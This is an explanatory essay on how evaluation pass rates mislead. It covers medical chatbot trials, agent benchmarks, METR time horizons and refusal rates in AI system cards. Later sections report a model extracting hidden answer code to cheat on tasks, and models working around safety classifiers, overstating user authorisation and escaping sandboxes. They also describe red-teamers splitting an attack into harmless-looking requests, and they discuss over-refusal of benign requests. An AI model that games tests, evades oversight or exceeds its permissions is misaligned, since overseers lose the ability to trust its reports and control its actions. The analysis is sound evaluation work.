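Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain, who used either a language model or their usual resources, such as an internet search, to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which the researchers also tested without human users.

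| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. Most failures to identify conditions arose in the conversation between user and model. If a perfect model lost the same share of its correct answers in conversation, its users would identify the condition only about 36% of the time. Better examination scores would therefore help little unless the models also became better at talking to patients.

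When tested without users and given the full scenario, the models chose the right action in little more than half of cases, so their success in naming conditions overstated their competence even in this test.

According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users often didn't know what information to provide and struggled to tell good advice from bad, and small changes in wording led to very different answers. Reuters gives the example of two people who described the same kind of brain haemorrhage. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

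The three models are now old, and no direct replication with newer ones appears to have been published, but there is some indirect evidence of progress. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. Three versions of GPT-5 each answered at least 39% correctly, while GPT-4o managed at most 15%. Because the test consists of known mistakes, these scores don't show how often the models would be wrong in ordinary use.

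Newer models may also be better at asking patients for missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests miss this skill because they start with a fully described case. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would show whether they have overcome the problem.

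### Examinations as a minimum check

An examination can still be useful as a minimum check, because people with no stake in the AI product wrote the questions and the cut score existed before the system did. The test is also cheap to run. The cheapest decision model that Freyer and colleagues tested cost less than one cent per 1,000 questions.

Witherspoon and colleagues accept that the examinations don't cover all the work and judgment required of a privacy professional, but argue that a pass indicates competence in the foundations. That is reasonable if the model has not seen the questions before and the buyer treats a pass as grounds for further testing. Llama 3 8B fell below the researchers' estimated cut scores on two of the four examinations, so a company could reject it without paying for a workplace trial.

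Rejecting systems in this way works only if competent ones nearly always pass, and the test format can make competent systems fail. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended insufficiently urgent care in more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that evaluation with other models. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 trials when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The difference was much smaller in a broader comparison, where it scored 64.1% on examination-style questions and 68.2% on realistic patient messages.

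The check is also more useful when the people using the system are trained. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew better than the Oxford participants which facts mattered and which suggestions were implausible, although the two trials also used different cases. A hospital could reasonably use an examination to choose which models to try with its doctors, but it would need a trial with patients before offering one of those models directly to them.

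## What counts as a pass in AI capability benchmarks

AI benchmark developers decide how good the work on each task must be to pass, how many attempts a system gets, and what the grader will accept. Any of these choices can change a task's pass rate by tens of percentage points, even when the system stays the same.

### The cut score on each task

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. Each task has about four components, such as a table or a written recommendation. A language model, GPT-5.4, scores each component from 1 to 5 against written descriptions, and the weighted average becomes a percentage, with 5 as 100%. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3.

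This is stricter than it sounds. Work that earns a 4 on every component scores 80% and fails. To pass, an agent with no score below 4 needs a 5 on components that make up at least a quarter of the total weight.

Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rates at five cut scores. The second column covers the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard, each a model with particular software and settings.

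| Cut score | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rank correlation with the 85% results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 62.3% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 50.6% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 42.9% | 1 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 29.9% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.868 |

Each extra point on the cut score between 80% and 90% lowers the overall pass rate by about 2.6 percentage points. Someone who reads only that an agent "completes 55% of everyday tasks" could as easily have read 75% or 34% if the cut score had been different.

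The ranking is much more stable. No other configuration beats both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at any of the five cut scores, and the order changes noticeably only at 95%, where two configurations pass nothing. But the same runs produce all five sets of results, and pass rates at 85% range from 9% to 55%, so the correlations would be high even if many neighbouring configurations swapped places. Some do swap, such as GPT-6 Sol, which beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 58% to 53% at a cut score of 80% but loses by 39% to 48% at 85%. Those gaps are only four and seven tasks, so either could be due to chance.

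The size of a lead also depends on the cut score. Opus 5.5 is 23 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 75%, 12 points ahead at 85% and level with it at 95%.

The minimum score of 3 for each component has little effect on the pass rate. Without it, the overall rate would rise from 31.7% to 32.1%, a difference of five runs out of 1,463. Raising the minimum to 4 lowers the rate to 28.8%. Removing the minimum changes little because a low score on any component already makes 85% hard to reach. On a task with four equally weighted components, 85% requires 17 of 20 points. An agent that scores 1 on any component can reach at most 16, and one that scores 2 passes only with a 5 on each of the other three. At a cut score of 75%, an agent could pass with scores of 5, 5, 4 and 1 if there were no minimum, so the minimum would probably matter more. Huang and colleagues varied the minimum only at 85%.

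The pass rate also depends on when the work is graded, because the grader checks claims against live web pages, where prices and dates change. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same work after 30 days, its average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4%. If every run scored five points lower, the overall pass rate would fall from 32% to 18%.

The study doesn't connect 85% to what a user would accept. Two people scored a sample of components, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but this validates the component scores rather than the cut score. The contrasting groups method would suit this problem. Users would judge which pieces of work they would accept without changes.

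### Partial credit and complete answers

Benchmark designers also choose whether to give partial credit. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) scores the same answers with and without it. The benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, with tasks such as valuing a carmaker or advising a hospital on a promotion. A language model checks each answer against a list of equally weighted criteria based on the instructor's solution.

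| Model | Average share of criteria met | Questions with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |

The questions have about 14 criteria each. If Sonnet 4.6 had an independent 88.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would fully answer about 18% of the questions. It fully answers half of them, so its misses must be concentrated in the other half.

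Requiring answers to meet every criterion separates the models better. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview is 6.8 points with partial credit and 17.6 points without it. The scoring method also changes which subject looks hardest. Marketing and sales has the lowest average with partial credit (80.1%), while operations and service management has the lowest share of complete answers (25.8%).

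Partial credit is a suitable measure for a consultant who will check a draft, but a company that plans to send answers to clients without checking them should look at the share of complete answers. Patel and colleagues describe the models' output as analytically strong drafts. They consider the stricter rule, which counts only complete answers, a conservative lower bound because an instructor might give a good grade to an incomplete answer to an open-ended question.

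That seems right, although neither figure reliably shows whether a model can be used unsupervised. The grader checks only the listed criteria, so an answer could meet them all and still contain a false statement elsewhere. When partial credit weights the criteria equally, an answer that meets 13 of 14 scores 93% whether it omits a minor figure or the recommendation. A benchmark can reduce this second problem by giving essential parts more weight or requiring a minimum score on them.

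Patel and colleagues also calculated that taking the best of three models' answers to each question would raise the average with partial credit to 92.8%. But picking the best answer requires the instructor's solution, which a user with a real business problem wouldn't have.

### Repeated attempts

The same difficulty arises when one system gets several attempts at a task. Suppose each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The chance of succeeding all five times is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. AI developers often call the first figure pass@5 and the second pass^5, names that are easy to confuse.

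| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 83.7% | 16.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 59.0% |

The chance of at least one success in five attempts suits work where a user can easily recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with proof-checking software can ask for five proofs and keep a valid one. The chance of at least three successes matters when a user can compare the answers, for example by running a calculation five times and taking the most common result. The chance that all five succeed is the right figure for a system that handles invoices every day unsupervised. For someone who will use the first answer they get, the single-attempt rate of 70% is best.

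A user with an unreliable checker can't count on the 99.8%. The AI grader in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Here it would accept 63 correct answers for every nine wrong ones, so a user who keeps the first accepted answer will have a correct one only about 87% of the time, and more attempts would barely raise that rate.

#### When attempts are not independent

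Attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, because a system that lacks some necessary knowledge will probably fail every time. At the extreme, a system might always solve 70% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its pass rate would then be 70% whether a pass required at least one success in five attempts or five out of five.

Real systems are somewhere in between. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

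If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks, its single-attempt rate across all tasks is 50%. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 66%, and its chance of five successes is 34%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 50% chance of success, those figures would be 97% and 3%. Extra attempts therefore help less than they would if that were true, but GPT-5 is also more dependable on the tasks it can do. A company that identifies those tasks could safely use it for them.

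METR normally makes six attempts at each task, which is too few to show that a system always succeeds. A system with an 80% chance of success per attempt would pass all six about 26% of the time, so the real pattern is probably somewhat less extreme than the division into thirds suggests.

Some retries are easy to overlook. On EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues discard any attempt interrupted by a timeout or technical failure and rerun the task until an attempt finishes. This is reasonable for comparing models, but if 10% of attempts failed this way in ordinary use, users would see a first-attempt pass rate of 49% rather than 54.5%.

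### The required success rate

METR includes the required success rate in its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system should complete with a given probability. METR times human experts on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the system's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

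Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k shows how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*. These figures imply that k is about 0.585, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The last three rows below extend the same curve and are not METR's estimates.

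| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the table shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is little assurance for someone who needs reliable work.

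A 50% horizon is useful when failure has minor consequences. If a programmer can tell within ten minutes whether the system has done a five-hour job, the system is worth trying even if it succeeds only half the time. But if an error would go unnoticed until a customer complained, the programmer needs a much higher success rate and should probably give the system much shorter tasks.

The two horizons don't always grow together. The 80% horizon had stayed between 27 and 32 minutes since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the 50% horizon jumped with Opus 4.5. One commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* calculated that chance could explain this and called the evidence for a widening gap weak. The 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over METR's longer record, which supports the commenter's view.

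#### The choice of tasks

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide, so this is only limited evidence that the measure is stable.

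Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon in this range will also be unstable, because a small change in the success rate can correspond to a large change in task length.

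### When a system cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter. The model often exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods the task had ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

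| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust, and has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

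Counting cheating as a success is the least defensible choice for someone who wants the work done, because a program that finds the expected answer in a hidden file would be useless where no such file exists. Counting it as a failure fairly measures what the user gets, but may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate. The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. Until then, the 11.3-hour figure is only a rough indication, and comparing it with a competing model's result requires knowing how that model's cheating was scored.

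### Tests that accept bad work

A model can pass a benchmark with inadequate work even without cheating. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a system a real problem from a software project and runs automatic tests on its solution. According to a METR note listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the people who maintain the software would not accept many of the passing solutions into the project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of them because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

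Some of the rejected solutions may still have fixed the problem. Maintainers also reject some code that people write, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside a rejection rate for human solutions. But a company that wants code it can use without rewriting should expect to get it on fewer tasks than the system passes. If a system passes 80% of tasks and maintainers would reject half of those solutions, it produces acceptable code on 40% of tasks.

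METR's own tasks have a similar limitation. They have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR acknowledges that most jobs don't. METR also found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Many of the designs might still have passed an automatic check that tested only whether they were complete and their code ran.

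In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons he estimates from METR's data are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. These ratios come from his own reconstruction, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides how success is judged. For example, METR's human times come from experts who are new to the project. An employee who knows it well might finish the same task much faster, so part of the gap may reflect how task length was measured. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to apply a benchmark's horizon directly to office work.

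### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that isn't in the instructions. If 5% of a benchmark's tests reject every solution that follows the instructions, a perfect system should score 95%. A system that scores 98% has either guessed some unstated requirements or seen the tests or their solutions before. Near that limit, a higher score could therefore be evidence of memorisation instead of greater skill.

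Tests that reject good work cause more scoring errors as systems improve, because there is more good work to reject, while tests that accept bad work matter most for weak systems. A benchmark that was accurate enough when systems solved 30% of its tasks may be too inaccurate to compare systems that solve over 90%.

Huang and colleagues tested the part of their grader that compares claims with web pages for both missed faults and false alarms. They planted 472 faults in agents' work, for example by changing a price or replacing a citation, and the grader caught 428 of them (90.7%). It also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). If 80 of every 100 claims were sound, the grader would flag about 18 unsound claims and nine sound ones, so about a third of its flags would be mistaken. EverydayBench limits the effect of these mistakes by treating a flag as evidence for the component scores rather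 than as an automatic fail.

Developers who look for faulty tests only among the tasks that good systems fail can find tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept incorrect work. Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, and an auditor finds that 40 of the 100 failed solutions were correct. The corrected score rises from 80% to 88%. But if 40 of the 400 passes were also wrong, the true score is still 80%, and the audit has made the score less accurate. To avoid this, the auditor needs to examine a random sample of passes as well as failures.

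## What high pass rates on safety tests support

In a refusal test, the developer sends an AI model a set of harmful requests and reports the share of responses that didn't facilitate the harm. That share is usually well above 90%. Rule-out tests measure a dangerous capability instead, so a high score on them is worrying.

### Refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release of its Claude models, describing the tests it ran. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a rate of 94.67%. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Mythos Preview card.

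| Model | Harmless response rate | Card and test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% (± 0.43) | August 2025, English only |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | August 2025, English only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 99.2% | Mythos Preview card, new category for illegal substances |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | Mythos Preview card, new category for illegal substances |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | September 2026, 16 policy areas in seven languages |
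| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | September 2026, 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | September 2026, 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | September 2026, 16 policy areas in seven languages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | September 2026, 16 policy areas in seven languages |

Anthropic changed the test several times over the period these rates cover, so rates from different cards aren't comparable. The rates rise and then fall, but that doesn't show that Claude models became safer for a while and then got worse. Opus 4.5, which came out between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, fits the same pattern with a rate of 99.78%.

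The 2025 test used only English prompts, and Anthropic had just added policy areas and replaced some prompts. The Mythos Preview card added illegal and controlled substances as a policy area. A change like that can lower the pass rate even if the model behaves exactly as before. If a model scores 99% on 15 categories of equal size and the developer adds a 16th on which it scores 80%, the overall rate falls to 97.8%.

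Anthropic gives current results for earlier models and warns that these differ from the figures in previous cards, so comparisons within one card are more reliable than comparisons across cards. Fable 5.1's rate is 1.67 percentage points below Opus 5's. If the published margins are 95% intervals, that gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic traces most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a rate slightly below Opus 5's, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

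Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi sees "noticeable slippage" on some safeguards measures, but adds that most rates are still very high and suspects that the model is often right where the marking guide counts it as wrong.

OpenAI's scores on one test in its system cards have also gone up and down. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. The last change raised the failure rate from 0.2% to 3.7%. The blogger complains that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures, and considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test. Without that description, readers can't use these scores to rank GPT-5.5 against a Claude model.

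### Refusals of benign requests

A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless. Developers therefore also test models on requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, such as general questions about treatment for eating disorders.

The table below converts Anthropic's results for both kinds of request into failures per 1,000. Anthropic ran the models on its API, the service for software developers, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation). It also ran them on claude.ai, its consumer site, with the site's system prompt, which includes safety instructions.

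| Model | Harmful responses, API | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

On the API, Sonnet 5 gave slightly fewer harmful responses than Opus 5, but it refused more than six times as many benign requests. Someone who saw only the harmless response rates would have missed the difference in refusals.

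The system prompt also changes the ranking. Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about one and a half times as often as Opus 5 on the API, but only a third as often on claude.ai. The API figures are therefore more relevant to a company that builds its own product on the API, unless it writes safety instructions similar to those on claude.ai. Neither figure reflects the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as classifiers that block some requests.

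Whether the system prompt is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much harm the responses could do. Suppose users send a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates above, the claude.ai prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses from Fable 5.1 and cause it to refuse about 3,400 benign requests, or about 70 for each harmful response prevented. That would be worthwhile if the harmful responses could get someone killed, but not if they only repeat information available in any library.

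The same trade-off appears when models work as agents. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 without production safeguards helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

### What zero failures leave open

A perfect score doesn't mean that a model never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

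(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

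The true failure rate could be much lower than these limits, or even zero. But a popular model may receive millions of requests, and to show a rate below one failure in a million, a developer would need about three million trials with no failures.

Anthropic's election test has 300 harmful prompts. Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all scored 100%, and Mythos 5.1 failed one prompt, scoring 99.67%. On a test of this size, a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.0%, and a single failure is consistent with a rate of up to 1.6%, so this difference is very weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is worse.

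The published margins hide this. Anthropic gives a margin of ± 0.66 points for Mythos 5.1's score of 99.67%, which would put the top of the range above 100%, and gives no margin for the perfect scores. The simple formula discussed with AusClinBench has the same two faults. A reader could easily conclude that only the 99.67% is in doubt and the perfect scores are certain.

The bound also assumes independent trials. One of Anthropic's newer tests, on influence operations, generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If a model handled all 160 conversations well and they were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.9%. If the ten conversations in a scenario always turned out the same way, the test would amount to only 16 trials, and the failure rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 17%. The right upper bound is probably between these two figures, and readers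 could estimate it if the developer published the results for each scenario.

Even a million independent trials would show only how the model handles requests like those in the test. Anthropic based its election prompts on patterns in real use, which makes the test more representative, but next year people will try things that aren't in the current data.

### Severity, long conversations and persistent users

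A harmless response rate counts every failure equally. Suppose a test has 900 requests that could lead to minor harm and 100 that could lead to severe harm. Model A fails on 40 of the minor ones, and Model B fails on five minor and five severe ones. B has the higher harmless response rate, 99% compared with 96%. But if one severe failure does as much harm as 100 minor ones, B's failures do more than 12 times as much harm in total as A's.

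Readers can also overestimate the risk, because some failures on refusal tests are mild. When users asked Fable 5.1 about illegal drugs, it tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says that many of these responses discouraged drug use, but its deliberately strict grading counted them as failures. Some doctors would consider advice on safer injection good practice. Publishing the failures by severity, or at least by subject, would help readers judge how serious they are.

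Single requests are also an easier test than conversations in which a user gradually reveals a harmful aim. The table shows results for the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Subject | Single harmful request, API | Long conversation, API | Long conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
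| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

A conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately throughout, which is a higher standard than not facilitating harm. In the conversations about self-harm, for example, reviewers objected to remarks that seemed to accept it as a way of coping, although the same responses discouraged it and directed the user to human support. The two columns of API results therefore measure partly different things. Still, someone who saw only the 99.30% would have had no reason to expect four in ten long conversations to fail.

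Refusal tests give the weakest evidence about users who keep rewording a request until it works. If each new wording had an independent 0.3% chance of success, a user who tried 1,000 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A model could therefore refuse all 1,000 prompts in a test and still comply at least once for nearly every user who tries that many wordings. Real users can also learn from each refusal, although developers can detect repeated attempts and close accounts.

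Developers study this risk with red teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic uses an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model, detect when the safeguards block it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also hired outside testers. One company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks and got nothing an attacker could use.

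Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but got no working attack from the model alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allowed each request by itself, so a refusal test that graded the requests one at a time would have recorded no failures.

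Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what an attacker could already do. The exercise is still better evidence about determined users than any refusal rate, but 74 hours is far less time than attackers will have after a release.

### Rule-out tests and saturation

Suppose that 99% of models with a dangerous capability would score above the trigger on a rule-out test, but only 10% of models without it would. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has the capability, a score below the trigger reduces that chance to 0.3%. A score above the trigger raises it to 71%, so the developer should examine the model more closely.

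As models improve in general, those that lack the dangerous capability also begin to do well on the test. If 95% of them score above the trigger, a high score raises the 20% chance only to 21%. A saturated rule-out test therefore no longer gives reassurance, and it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. (In terms of the likelihood ratios described earlier, the ratio for a high score has fallen from 9.9 to about 1.)

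Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards so that refusals wouldn't look like inability. The score was within the range Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated.

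It is fair to call the result inconclusive, since simulated targets may be much easier to influence than people. But an inconclusive result is no reason to lower the estimate of the risk from what it was before the test. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as reached until a harder test, ideally with human participants, produced a low score. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training later did slightly worse on the test than Mythos 5.1 and better than Opus 5. If the test is saturated, the small gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

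#### Scores close to the threshold

A measurement close to the threshold also can't rule a capability out. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI research and development. The system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that using the model internally had not doubled it. thezvi objects that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave a speed-up of two times or more.

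The objection is sound, because the whole interval would have to be below two to rule out a doubling. The blogger reports that the day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based that decision on what it expects from future models, so it wasn't conceding that Mythos 5.2 had doubled the pace.

For biological weapons, Anthropic relies partly on exercises with human experts. In the exercises for Mythos 5.2, no team using the model produced a plan that scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model doesn't reach its higher biological threshold, and thezvi agrees. However, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without the model.

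The blogger asks what number would have changed Anthropic's mind. The question matters because a developer that hasn't fixed a trigger in advance can find a reason why each slightly higher score isn't high enough. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 shows how this could happen. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold partly because the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses may well be real obstacles, but outsiders can't tell which of them a future model would have to overcome.

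### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (discussed in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had previously rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers didn't intend) as "very low". In the September card, it raised the rating to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

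Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the incidents, has the highest harmless response rate of the five models in the September card. These facts are consistent because refusal tests measure how a model answers harmful requests, while the incidents concerned what models did during tasks set by their own developer.

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from three breaches without knowing how many similar tests the models took. The breaches matter because Anthropic's earlier evidence had supported a lower rating. They would have been less surprising if that evidence had covered the behaviour in question, so they also cast doubt on how well it covered other behaviour. A single serious failure of an unexpected kind can therefore outweigh thousands of passes on a test that never included the situation. It is hard to judge how far the rating moved because "low" and "very low" aren't numbers.

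Monitoring a model's real work can catch some failures that test designers didn't think of. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. But this figure includes only the cases that monitoring detected, and Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection.

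Anthropic has since tested for this kind of failure more directly. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that alignment testing now includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it.

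| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

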